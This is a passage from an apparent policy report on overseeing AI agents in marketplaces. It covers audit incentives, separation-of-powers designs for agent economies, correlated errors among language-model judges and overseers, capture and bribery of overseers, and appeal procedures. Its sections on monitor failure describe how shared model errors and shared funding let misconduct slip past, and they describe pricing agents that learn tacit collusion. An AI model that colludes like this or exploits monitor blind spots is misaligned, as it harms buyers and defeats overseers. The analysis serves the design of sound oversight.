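4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories that had stayed in the old system, so that Duflo and colleagues could compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

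| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings for airborne particles that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings for airborne particles that back-checkers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checkers found that 59% did. The reform greatly reduced false reports but did not end them.

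Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported higher pollution under the reformed rules, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors. There is also tentative evidence that a recent back-check made auditors more accurate at factories in the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those audits too.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories seem to have made the largest cuts, probably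 because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but every auditor in the reformed system received the new terms at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor gains by being known as lenient, whatever the central fund pays her.

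#### What carries over to AI agents

A marketplace could copy much of this. If an audit costs $200, an annual levy of $240 on each of 1,000 sellers would pay for one audit of every seller and a second audit of one in five. The second auditor could run the same test on the same sales log without travelling, so repeating every audit might be affordable.

Deciding what counts as an accurate audit is harder. A factory's emissions have a true level that two laboratories can measure in the same way, but two auditors who assume different costs for a charger seller will calculate different amounts of regret from identical records. Testing the agent directly can also give inconsistent results, since the OpenAI models in Tran and Yu's experiment repeated their own answer less than half the time. Paying auditors to agree would then partly reward luck, and it might encourage them to report whatever they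 expected the next auditor to find.

The seller could also replace the agent's model in the ten days between an audit and a back-check, so the first auditor would have to preserve a copy. Finding enough auditors may be difficult. The study by Duflo and colleagues included 42 audit firms in its first year, but only a few organisations may be able to test advanced agents, and they may all depend on developers for access. Assigning auditors at random gives little protection if they all need the same developer's goodwill.

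Honest reports changed the factories' behaviour because the factories had reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. Charger sellers who expected no penalty could leave their prices at $22 even after an accurate audit.

### Two designs for agent economies

Two 2026 proposals from the NetX Foundation, which is designing a blockchain for agents, would build separate roles into the software that agents use to deal with each other. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, which makes it hard for any one of them to alter.

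*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) uses "logic monopoly" to describe an agent that plans, carries out and evaluates its own work. The paper proposes splitting every job between three branches. The first sets the task and its limits in a smart contract, a blockchain program that applies its own terms automatically. Agents in the second branch do the work inside secure hardware. The third checks the result before its release and refers disputes to a "Judicial DAO", an online organisation that makes decisions under rules written in software.

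Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, adapt this to agents that belong to different people.

| Role | Who performs it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-making | Agents propose and vote on tasks, budgets and deadlines | They cannot change the constitution, the voting procedure or how the system scores their reputations |
| Execution | Software applies the contracts, and agents compete for the work | It can act only within the contracts |
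| Judging | A panel of people can freeze agents, order sanctions and amend the constitution | It has at least five members, none of whom may own a participating agent |

This design has no separate branch for monitoring. Software that looks for unusual behaviour can freeze an agent's work until the panel decides what to do. People also write the constitution and own the agents, and an owner loses a deposit if her agent misbehaves.

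To pass a rule, at least five agents must sponsor a proposal. The agents debate it and rank the alternatives, and the vote counts if 60% take part. A program then checks that the winner fits the constitution, and another program turns it into a contract. Four "clerk" agents, which have no vote, run this process. One registers identities, one chairs debates, one supplies evidence and one writes the contracts.

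This suits agents that divide work on a joint project, but it would not by itself protect charger buyers. If the sellers' agents voted on terms of sale, they could approve a minimum price of $22. The constitutional check covers budgets, the agents' abilities, the separation of the branches and whether the tasks fit together. It would reject the minimum price only if people had already written protection for buyers into the constitution.

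Neither paper has yet shown that separation works. Ruan illustrates the first design with an imagined cross-border payment. For AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang set out 23 hypotheses in advance and designed a main experiment with 200 agents. In April 2026 they were running that experiment but had no results to report, and had completed only pilots with five agents and mock contracts.

The main experiment compares four versions of an agent economy: one with no rules, one with rules in the agents' instructions, one with binding contracts, and one that adds rewards, penalties and judging. None of the four gives all the powers to a single body, so a good result would support enforcement without showing that separating the roles had helped. A program that follows fixed rules also replaces the human judges, so the experiment cannot show how people would use their powers.

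#### Who controls the branches

Overseers are captured when they come to serve the interests of those they watch. Ruan argues that placing the two groups in different institutional units prevents this, but one owner can control both units even if they have different names and separate software. Who appoints and pays the people in each unit matters more than whether the units are formally separate.

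By that standard, AgentCity's separation is incomplete. The panel that orders sanctions can also amend the constitution, so its members may judge cases under rules they wrote. The founders supply the clerks, and Ruan and Zhang assume these are trustworthy. Anyone who controlled the clerks could influence the evidence agents see before a vote and the resulting contract. As described, the rules bar owners of participating agents from the panel, but not people who finance the economy.

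The branches also share a treasury. Confiscated deposits help fund "governance rewards", insurance and running costs. Under the default settings, the treasury takes in $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700. Ruan and Zhang would close the gap by adjusting the settings. But if panel members drew their pay from the same treasury, they could also close the gap by confiscating more deposits.

Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing a majority of the panel would cost 67% to 80% of the value of the project at stake. For a $70,000 project with seven judges, each judge deposits $10,000, so five bribes that fully covered the deposits would cost $50,000. Tirole's condition suggests this estimate may be too high. A judge who sees only a 20% chance of losing her deposit might accept a little over $2,000, which would bring the total down to about $10,000.

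The panel also needs five of its seven votes to take a corrupt judge's deposit, so three corrupt judges could protect each other unless the watchdog that Ruan and Zhang add to the design can act without the panel's approval.

Separate branches may also run on the same AI model. Ruan and Zhang warn that a compromised model provider could weaken misconduct detection and contract writing at once, and recommend using several providers. Ruan's broader design would still run every branch on NetX's own blockchain, so a marketplace that adopted it would depend on one supplier.

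### When combined roles work better

An exchange that sees every order can stop a faulty trading agent within a second, while four separate bodies might take weeks to pass the case between them. Each month of delay costs the charger buyers $20,000. When the same staff investigate cases and write the rules, they also learn which rules fail and can rewrite them. If one body does every job and the price stays at $22, the public knows whom to blame, whereas a separate monitor and enforcer can blame each other.

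American stock exchanges largely regulated themselves for much of the twentieth century. Their members wrote rules, policed one another and expelled cheats. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC to supervise the exchanges but left them much of the daily work. This arrangement had advantages because members paid for the policing and knew the business well, and an exchange with a reputation for fraud could expect to lose customers.

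The arrangement failed badly where members profited together. In the early 1990s, dealers on Nasdaq could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they examined. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Soon after newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, dealers in several of the largest stocks began quoting odd eighths, and the gap for those stocks fell by about half.

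The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) owned Nasdaq and also policed its dealers. Using ordinary price records, two outsiders exposed a pricing pattern that NASD had not stopped despite having far better access. In 1996 the SEC concluded that NASD had failed to enforce its rules and had given dealers too much influence. NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary and agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

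In 2005, the SEC found that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had failed to police floor traders who profited at their customers' expense. In 2007, NASD combined with the part of the NYSE that regulated brokers to form FINRA, which does not run a stock exchange.

This did not separate all the roles. FINRA writes rules for brokers, investigates them and hears the cases against them, although the SEC can review its decisions. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The exchanges also kept responsibility for their own markets, and in 2016 the NYSE took back much of the surveillance it had been paying FINRA to do.

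These cases involved human traders in one country, but the incentives would be similar with AI agents. An exchange has good reason to stop the trader who places false buy orders, because she cheats its other customers, who can move to another exchange. It is also the best body to act first, because it has the data and can act quickly. The marketplace has much weaker reasons to stop the charger cartel, since it earns commission on the higher price and most buyers never learn that they overpaid. An outside body should investigate that case, even if it takes longer.

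The need for a separate judge also depends on the sanction. An exchange that wrongly pauses an agent for an hour may cost the owner a few trades, but wrongly banning her for life can destroy her business, so someone who did not bring the case should decide on a ban. For example, the exchange could be allowed to suspend an agent for up to 48 hours, then have to hand the agent's records to an outside judge, who alone could order a fine or a ban.

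Small marketplaces may be unable to afford separate bodies for these roles. The charger cartel costs buyers $240,000 a year, so an independent monitor and judge that cost $300,000 would not be worth it for that case alone. Ten marketplaces could share them for $30,000 each. The shared bodies would then be a single target for capture, which is one reason to have more than one regulator. Sellers would still need an appeal body independent of both the judge and the marketplaces that paid her.

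## Using several overseers instead of one

If ten marketplaces share one overseer and it misses the charger cartel, or takes money to ignore it, no other overseer is there to catch it. Plurality of overseers means more than one can detect and report the same misconduct, and none can silence the others. Two related arrangements are easily confused with this one but guard against different failures.

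| Arrangement | Example in the charger market | Guards against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several overseers watch the same conduct | A competition authority and a consumer group both search the price records | One overseer missing or ignoring a case | Both may make the same mistake |
| Each overseer watches a different part | One body holds the price records and another holds the supplier invoices | One body knowing enough to sell its silence for a high price | Some misconduct shows up only when someone combines the parts |
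| Overseers watch one another | An inspector rechecks a sample of the authority's closed cases | A careless or corrupt overseer | The overseers may protect each other |

Dividing the evidence among several overseers doesn't by itself ensure that one can catch what another fails to report. If the overseer with the price records doesn't report a problem, the overseer with the invoices may have no reason to suspect one.

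### Combining two overseers' flags

Suppose two overseers each catch 60% of colluding sellers and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones, and their mistakes are independent. If a flag from either opens a case, a colluder escapes only when both miss it, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the pair catches 84%. But the share of honest sellers wrongly flagged by at least one overseer rises to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²).

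If both overseers must flag a seller, the pair catches only 36% of colluders (0.6 × 0.6) but wrongly accuses just 0.25% of honest sellers (0.05 × 0.05). In a marketplace with 20 colluders and 980 honest sellers, one overseer would flag 12 colluders and 49 honest sellers. Acting on either overseer's flag would catch about 17 colluders but wrongly accuse about 96 honest sellers, while requiring both flags would catch about 7 colluders and wrongly accuse about 2 honest sellers.

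A flag from either overseer is enough for steps that are easy to reverse, such as preserving an agent's logs, asking for invoices or pausing an agent for an hour. Requiring both flags is better for fines and bans, which can ruin an honest business. An authority can use the two rules in sequence, letting either overseer open a case but punishing only if both find misconduct. The final catch rate can be higher than 36%, because an overseer that saw nothing odd in the prices may find misconduct once it has the invoices.

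All of this depends on the two overseers making independent mistakes. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the pair catches 60% of colluders and wrongly flags 5% of honest sellers under either rule, which is no better than one overseer alone.

### Shared mistakes among AI overseers

A marketplace can add another AI overseer for very little money, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

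Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models with no obvious connection. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A marketplace that bought one overseer from each company might therefore get two that are nearly identical.

Overlap between an overseer and the agents it watches also matters. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own. An overseer that runs on the same model as a seller's agent might similarly approve a decision because it would have made the same one.

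#### How many overseers a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the overlap in errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

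effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Rewording the instructions barely changed how much their errors overlapped, and asking the models to reason step by step increased the overlap. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

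Newer models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were only as informative as about 1.4 independent judges. Among the leading models they tested, models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company.

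The table uses a correlation of 0.56 for the two overseers in the charger market, assuming it is the same for missed colluders and false flags.

| Result | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.56 | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either flag: colluders caught | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Either flag: honest sellers flagged | 9.75% | 7.1% | 5% |
| Both flags: colluders caught | 36% | 49% | 60% |
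| Both flags: honest sellers flagged | 0.25% | 2.9% | 5% |

The largest change is in the last row. Requiring both overseers to flag a seller before a ban is meant to protect honest sellers, but correlated overseers would wrongly accuse about 29 of them instead of 2. The figures are illustrative, because these experiments tested judgments about text, not about market misconduct.

If AI overseers share errors, an honest seller banned by one marketplace's overseer could also easily be banned by the next one's. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those rejected everywhere were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the difference is error.

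### Making their mistakes differ

Mixing strong and weak models adds more independence than mixing brands. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five smaller, downloadable models raised this to 3.8. But more independence did not always produce better decisions. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%. On another, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68%. It may therefore make sense to review a decision when a weaker overseer disagrees, without giving that overseer an equal vote.

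Giving overseers different evidence should further reduce the overlap in their mistakes, although none of these studies tested this in a market. If a supplier raises its price and twenty honest sellers pass the increase on, any overseer that sees only the sellers' prices may suspect a cartel, whichever model it uses. An overseer that also sees the supplier's invoices would not make that mistake.

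It helps for overseers to use different methods, for the same reason. A test of how Tran and Yu's agents responded to a price cut could separate those that were colluding from those that had merely misread the market, which even ten price screens could not have done.

People are another source of variety. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth four to six independent judges, roughly twice as many as the nine models, though the estimate treats the people as interchangeable. The error measurements therefore offer a practical reason to keep people involved. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue on democratic grounds for many centres of human oversight, and against simply adding layers of algorithmic controllers.

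Separate funding also makes overseers less likely to share a reason to stay quiet. Two overseers paid by the marketplace might both find the charger cartel and say nothing. A consumer group funded by its members' subscriptions has no commission to protect, even if it uses the same software.

An authority can measure how much overseers' errors overlap before relying on them. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers. For market overseers, these could include past cartels, simulated cartels, and honest sellers who share a supplier. If two overseers each wrongly flag 5% of honest sellers, both would flag about one seller in 400 if their errors were independent, but about twelve if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

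### Dividing information to make capture harder

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue that splitting tasks and monitoring tools among several regulators can protect against capture even if none of them cares about the public interest. Their argument extends Tirole's model, in which an authority must make honest reporting worth more to a supervisor than a bribe.

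As a simplified example, suppose a seller loses $5,000 if one piece of evidence against it comes out, and another $1,000 if a second does. A regulator that holds both pieces can demand up to $6,000 from the seller to stay silent, so the authority would have to offer the regulator a $6,000 reward for reporting.

Suppose one regulator sees only the price records and another sees only the invoices. The first finds evidence of collusion but doesn't know what the second has found. If the second has nothing to report, the first regulator's silence is worth $5,000 to the seller. If the second is about to report, that silence is worth only $1,000, because the seller will lose the $5,000 anyway. The most the first regulator can demand and be sure of getting is therefore $1,000. The same is true of the second, so a $1,000 reward for each is enough to keep both honest.

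The result depends on regulators making only "safe" demands, which the seller would accept whatever else is true about it, as Laffont and Martimort state explicitly. A regulator willing to gamble could demand $4,500 and hope that the other regulator had found nothing. If the other regulator found nothing half the time, the gamble would be worth at least $2,250 on average, and a $1,000 reward would no longer keep the first regulator honest.

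The example also assumes that the regulators don't share information or negotiate jointly with the seller. Two AI overseers that query the same database or are run by the same company would violate this assumption.

Dividing oversight among regulators can also make regulation less efficient. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) models two regulators who act one after the other. Compared with a single regulator, they leave the firm less profit from its private information but also reduce economic efficiency. Both papers are theoretical, so they show how dividing oversight could help or hurt but don't measure the effect in practice.

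### Overseers that can stop one another

Overseers can also check each other's decisions. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) considers a regulator that may side with the industry it oversees. Public hearings give advocacy groups a chance to change the regulator's proposals, and how much the hearings help depends partly on how effective those groups are.

In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) analyze what using several overseers can guarantee when agents make decisions one after another. An agent is "responsible" for a harmful outcome if, at some point, it could have prevented all harm whatever the others did afterwards. A system has k-oversight if every possible harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

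In their example, six factories take turns dumping waste into three lakes. Each factory can reach two of the lakes, and a lake's fish die only if all four factories beside it dump there. One agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can save all the fish by sending one load to each lake, because the other agent's factories can add at most two more loads to any lake. The fish die only if both agents fail to do this, so the system has two-oversight.

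Two-oversight protects against one faulty or rogue agent, because another agent always has the power to prevent the harm. To protect against k agents that collude, a system needs (k + 1)-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever k-oversight is possible, k agents are enough to provide it if the designer divides control among them correctly. It isn't always possible; in a smaller version with three factories, where two loads are enough to kill a lake's fish, no division of control provides two-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov also give an efficient algorithm that checks whether a given decision process allows k-oversight and, if so, assigns control.

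In share trading, an order might pass through a broker and then an exchange, either of which can reject it. If a manipulative order gets through, both had the power to stop it, so the arrangement provides two-oversight. Two-oversight of wrongful bans requires the opposite rule, because each overseer must be able to block a ban. Two overseers can't each have the power both to impose a ban alone and to block one, since there would be no way to settle a disagreement. A market therefore has to decide, for each sanction, whether it is worse to impose it wrongly or to fail to impose it when it is deserved.

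The two-oversight guarantee covers what agents could do, not whether they will do it or recognise the harm in time. It also assumes that they take turns acting. Two independent checkers that each miss 40% of manipulative orders meet the definition of two-oversight but together still let 16% through.

### The principal watches the agent, and the marketplace watches the population

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes how two levels of overseers could monitor agents from different organisations in a marketplace with common rules. Each principal watches its own agent, including the agent's messages and reasoning records, but can't see inside its rivals' agents. The marketplace can watch everyone's prices and look for patterns that no single seller would notice.

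In one example, several retailers use agents to set prices. Nobody tells the agents to collude, but each learns that rivals match its discounts and often follow its price rises. A retailer that finds this logic in its agent's reasoning records must report this to the marketplace and withdraw the agent. If the retailers miss it, the marketplace detects the matching price rises and automatically suspends the agents involved.

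The two levels use different evidence, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. Both may still prefer to do nothing, because the sellers and the marketplace earn more while the price stays high. Reid and colleagues recognise that sellers profit from collusion, and suggest that the marketplace's terms should require sellers to monitor their agents and share the results. The marketplace's commission is a reason to also give an outside overseer access to both sets of records.

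Automatic suspension is the least convincing part of the example, because honest sellers with a common supplier also raise their prices together. The marketplace could instead respond to a suspicious price pattern by demanding the agents' reasoning records, and suspend the agents only if both kinds of evidence suggest collusion. It would need to act faster if the agents were about to crash a market, but it can take another week to investigate a charger price that has been high for six months.

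Someone also has to be able to link the records from the two levels. Reid and colleagues propose shared identities for agents and tamper-evident logs, with each organisation digitally signing the records of its own agents' actions. They also point out that competitors are likely to use the same few commercial models, and that nobody can check this unless the common rules require disclosure. A marketplace that knew which models its sellers used could choose a different one for its own overseer. The framework is only proposed and the retail example is hypothetical, so there are no results yet on how much misconduct the two levels would catch together.

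### What a second overseer costs

Having a second overseer audit all 1,000 sellers at $200 each would cost $200,000. If its mistakes were independent of the first overseer's, it would catch about five more colluders. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, it would catch about two more. A second opinion on only the 61 sellers that the first overseer flagged would cost $12,200 and could reduce the number of honest sellers accused from 49 to 2. A marketplace with little money should probably pay for second opinions on flagged sellers before it pays for a second audit of every seller.

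Each overseer may also do less because it expects the other to act. If both cut back until each catches only 35% of colluders, together they catch about 58% (1 − 0.65²), slightly less than one diligent overseer would have caught alone.

Divided responsibility also leaves gaps. In the flash crash of May 2010, heavy selling began in stock-index futures, which the CFTC oversees, and spread within minutes to shares, which the SEC oversees. The two agencies had to investigate together because neither oversaw both markets.

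Overseers with overlapping responsibilities may issue conflicting orders. A privacy regulator might tell a marketplace to delete its agents' logs after 30 days, while a competition authority tells it to keep them for five years. The marketplace can't obey both and could be fined for ignoring either.

Firms may also look for the mildest overseer. Albrecht, Bronfman and Messenheimer note that having two regulators for US financial firms may add costs, but that competition between regulators can benefit firms by giving them a choice. That choice can harm people outside the deal. In 2007, Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, changed its legal status and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Critics saw the move as an attempt to find a lenient regulator. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010, after several of the largest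 firms it supervised had collapsed.

### Lead authorities and shared evidence

Naming one overseer to lead each kind of case prevents many of these conflicts. The lead would decide which orders apply, and the others would send it their evidence. To keep the overseers from waiting on each other, the rules could let another one take over if the lead does nothing for, say, 60 days.

A lead authority can become a single point of failure, as European privacy law illustrates. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases, so Ireland is responsible for many large American technology companies. It initially proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for not telling people enough about how it used their data. Regulators in other countries objected, and a board of all the regulators told Ireland to raise the amount. Ireland fined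 WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021. The right to object made the lead regulator less able to protect a company, but it also lengthened the case.

Minimum standards can discourage firms from shopping for a lenient overseer. If every overseer must apply the same basic rules and accept rechecks of its closed cases, a firm gains less by switching. An overseer's income also should not depend on how many firms choose it.

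Sharing evidence closes gaps and avoids collecting the same records twice, but it can make overseers less independent. An overseer that reads another's conclusion first may simply agree with it. Sharing also weakens Laffont and Martimort's protection against bribery, which relies on each regulator not knowing what the other has found.

Overseers can preserve much of that independence by filing their findings before they exchange information. In the charger case, one overseer could examine the prices while another examined the invoices. Each would file a sealed finding with a neutral registry before seeing the other's, and the registry would release both findings and the underlying records to the lead authority. If one reported collusion and the other found nothing, the lead authority would have to explain in writing which it believed. An overseer that had taken a bribe to stay silent would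 have a false finding on file, alongside the records that contradicted it.

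## Contesting an overseer's decisions

Two overseers can examine separate evidence, agree and still be wrong. People harmed by the mistake need contestation, a procedure for challenging what an overseer did or failed to do, and for getting it changed.

### Who needs to challenge what

Suppose the marketplace suspends a woman who sells phone cases. Her supplier raised its prices in March, her agent passed on the increase on the same day as 14 other sellers' agents, and a screen wrongly flagged this as collusion. She wants her account back and has the supplier's emails as evidence.

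A trader who bought 9,000 shares at $10.02 because of a false buy order has the opposite complaint. He overpaid by $180. The exchange investigated the cancelled order and closed the case, but he wants it reopened, and his only evidence is the record of his own purchase.

A consumer group may object to a rule rather than to a decision about one seller. For example, it may want to lower a $15,000 monthly sales threshold for identity checks because all twenty charger sellers fall below it.

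Appeal systems mostly serve people like the phone-case seller, the subject of the decision. The others must first establish standing, the right to bring a challenge. An overseer that hears only people with a substantial loss excludes the charger buyers, who lose $2 each, and the consumer group, which loses nothing. But if it hears everyone, a seller can harass a cheaper rival with complaints. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) suggests objective criteria to keep out vexatious complainants, and opposes admitting groups by invitation only. A marketplace might accept challenges from any buyer with a receipt and any consumer group that publishes its accounts.

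A hedge fund's complaint may have revived one of India's largest market manipulation cases. In July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's financial markets regulator, barred the American trading firm Jane Street and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees, more than $500 million. Jane Street denies manipulating the market. According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, the firm's lawyer told a tribunal that two reviews in 2024 had cleared it, and that SEBI looked again after a hedge fund based in the United Arab Emirates complained and met one of SEBI's board members.

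If SEBI is right about the manipulation, the complaint corrected a serious mistake. But Jane Street is still trying to find out why the complaint had so much influence. If outsiders had a formal way to submit such complaints, they would be on record and the accused could answer them.

### From notice to compensation

The table follows the phone-case seller through a full procedure.

| Step | What she receives | What can go wrong without it |
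|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message to her, and not only to her agent, on the day of the suspension | She blames a software fault while the time to appeal runs out |
| Reasons | The dates on which her price changes looked suspicious | She can only deny a vague charge of "suspicious pricing" |
| Access to evidence | The comparison with the 14 other sellers | She can't show that they all use the same supplier |
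| Chance to answer | Time to send in the supplier's emails | The reviewer hears only the overseer's side |
| Independent reviewer | Someone who did not bring the case and gains nothing from the result | The overseer confirms its own mistake |
| Deadline | A decision within a day or two | She wins after her customers have left |
| Restoration | Her account, reviews and search ranking as they were | She returns at the bottom of the search results |
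| Compensation | Payment for lost sales | She bears the cost, and the overseer has less reason to reduce false alarms |

Overseers have a legitimate reason to leave some details out of their explanations. If the marketplace announces that it flags sellers who change prices together ten times in 100 days, a cartel can avoid being flagged by stopping at nine. The marketplace can still tell the phone-case seller which of her price changes looked suspicious without revealing the threshold.

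Giving her access to the evidence is harder because the case against her depends partly on her rivals' records. The marketplace could replace the 14 sellers' names with numbers, or show the full records only to an adviser who agrees not to pass them on. Disputes over access can take a long time. Jane Street asked for order logs, details of its trading partners and SEBI's correspondence with the stock exchange. On 21 October 2026, 15 months after the ban, the tribunal had still not ruled on the request, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

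A trader who overpaid for shares may not know that the exchange opened a case, so he can't object when the exchange closes it. The exchange could publish a notice of each closed investigation, giving the share, the time of the trades and its reasons for closing the case, but no names.

### Trading while the case is open

A provisional measure is one that an overseer imposes before it has decided the case. If the marketplace suspends every seller its screen flagged, including the 49 honest ones, and takes five days to review them, the honest sellers lose a total of 245 days of trading. A one-day review would reduce this to 49 days.

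Faster reviews need more staff. If each of the 67 cases takes three hours, the marketplace needs about 25 reviewers to finish in a day, compared with five to finish in five working days. But it could keep the five reviewers and suspend each seller only on the day a reviewer is free to hear her case. The honest sellers would still lose only 49 days. The 18 colluders would trade for an extra two days each on average, which would cost buyers about $1,200.

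The marketplace should also ask whether to suspend the sellers at all. A provisional suspension is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × L

Here p is the chance that the flagged seller is guilty, H is the daily harm that suspension would prevent if she is, and L is the daily profit she would lose if she is innocent. About 27% of the screen's flags are correct, so p is about 0.27. H is about $33, the amount by which each charger seller overcharges buyers per day, and L might be $50. Suspending one flagged seller therefore has an expected benefit of about $9 a day and an expected cost of about $37, so the marketplace should let her trade. Suspending the 18 charger sellers could also leave buyers worse off, because they would have to rely on the two colluders the screen missed.

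If the agent that places false buy orders takes $180 from other traders 40 times a day, H is $7,200. Even if the chance of guilt is still only 27% and a pause would cost an honest trader $500 a day, pausing the agent has an expected benefit of about $1,900 a day and an expected cost of about $370. The exchange should therefore pause it immediately and hear from its owner afterwards.

Escrow suits the charger sellers better. They keep trading, but a neutral third party holds $2 from each sale until the review ends. If the sellers colluded, the money goes back to the buyers, whom the marketplace can identify from its sales records. If not, it goes to the sellers. A seller with 500 sales a month would have about $167 in escrow after five days, and the delay would cost her at most 14 cents at an interest rate of 6%. A longer hold could be more serious, since $2 may be more than her profit on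 a $22 charger and she still has to pay her supplier.

### SEBI's six-day ban

In August 2026, SEBI combined a ban with a demand for money. India had just begun to set closing share prices by auction. SEBI alleged that on 13 August a Mauritius-based unit of JPMorgan and an Indian broker, Mansi, placed large orders near the top of the permitted price range and then cancelled many of them, moving a share index on which they held options. Shetty and Chakraborty report in *Sebi's swift action against JPMorgan unit seen as warning to traders* that SEBI barred both firms within six days, whereas it had often taken years to issue such orders.

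The journalists Chakraborty and Bhatia report that an alert from SEBI's AI and machine-learning tools was one of the factors behind the case, and that SEBI requires officials to review its AI systems' output. The case is therefore a precedent for contesting an overseer that uses AI, not for policing traders' AI agents.

SEBI issued the 46-page order before it had heard from either firm. The firms had 21 days to respond and could ask for a hearing (Business Today, *CAS case*). SEBI also ordered a fuller examination that would not depend on its initial findings. The firms could trade again once they had paid over their alleged gains of 36.8 million rupees ($385,000), of which 29.6 million came from the JPMorgan unit (Aris, *India bars JPMorgan unit over Sensex closing auction manipulation*, 2026). By 9 September, SEBI had lifted the ban on both firms while its investigation continued (Business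 Standard, *India lifts ban on JPMorgan Chase & Co unit in index manipulation*, 2026).

The payment secured the disputed money without keeping the firms out of the market for the whole investigation. But this condition is much easier for a large bank to meet than for a small trader, who might stay banned because she can't raise the cash. It could also mean that no one tests whether the original alert was right. The JPMorgan unit was likely to ask SEBI for clarification rather than appeal immediately, according to Business Standard's *JPMorgan India unit to argue that any regulatory breach was technical* (2026). When paying is cheaper than appealing, an overseer can issue weak orders and rarely lose a case.

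Provisional orders can also last for months. On 3 June 2026, SEBI issued one against Rajesh Exports, a gold company it suspected of misstating its accounts. SEBI confirmed the restrictions in October but said this was not a final finding, according to Mint's *Sebi bars Rajesh Mehta from trading in Rajesh Exports*. An overseer has a reason to finish its investigation if its order lapses unless it proves its case by a fixed date.

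### Appeals against online platforms in Europe

The European Union already gives marketplace sellers many of the steps in the table. Under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a platform that suspends a seller for breaking the law or the platform's terms must give reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. Larger platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the suspension, and can't leave the decisions on them entirely to software.

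A seller who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays most of the cost. The body normally has to decide within 90 days, which is far too long for a small business that has lost its only source of sales. Its decision does not bind the platform, but the seller can still go to court.

The Act also lets outsiders who report an illegal listing use the same complaint system if the platform leaves the listing up. This works well for a counterfeit charger but probably not for the cartel, because no single listing at $22 is illegal.

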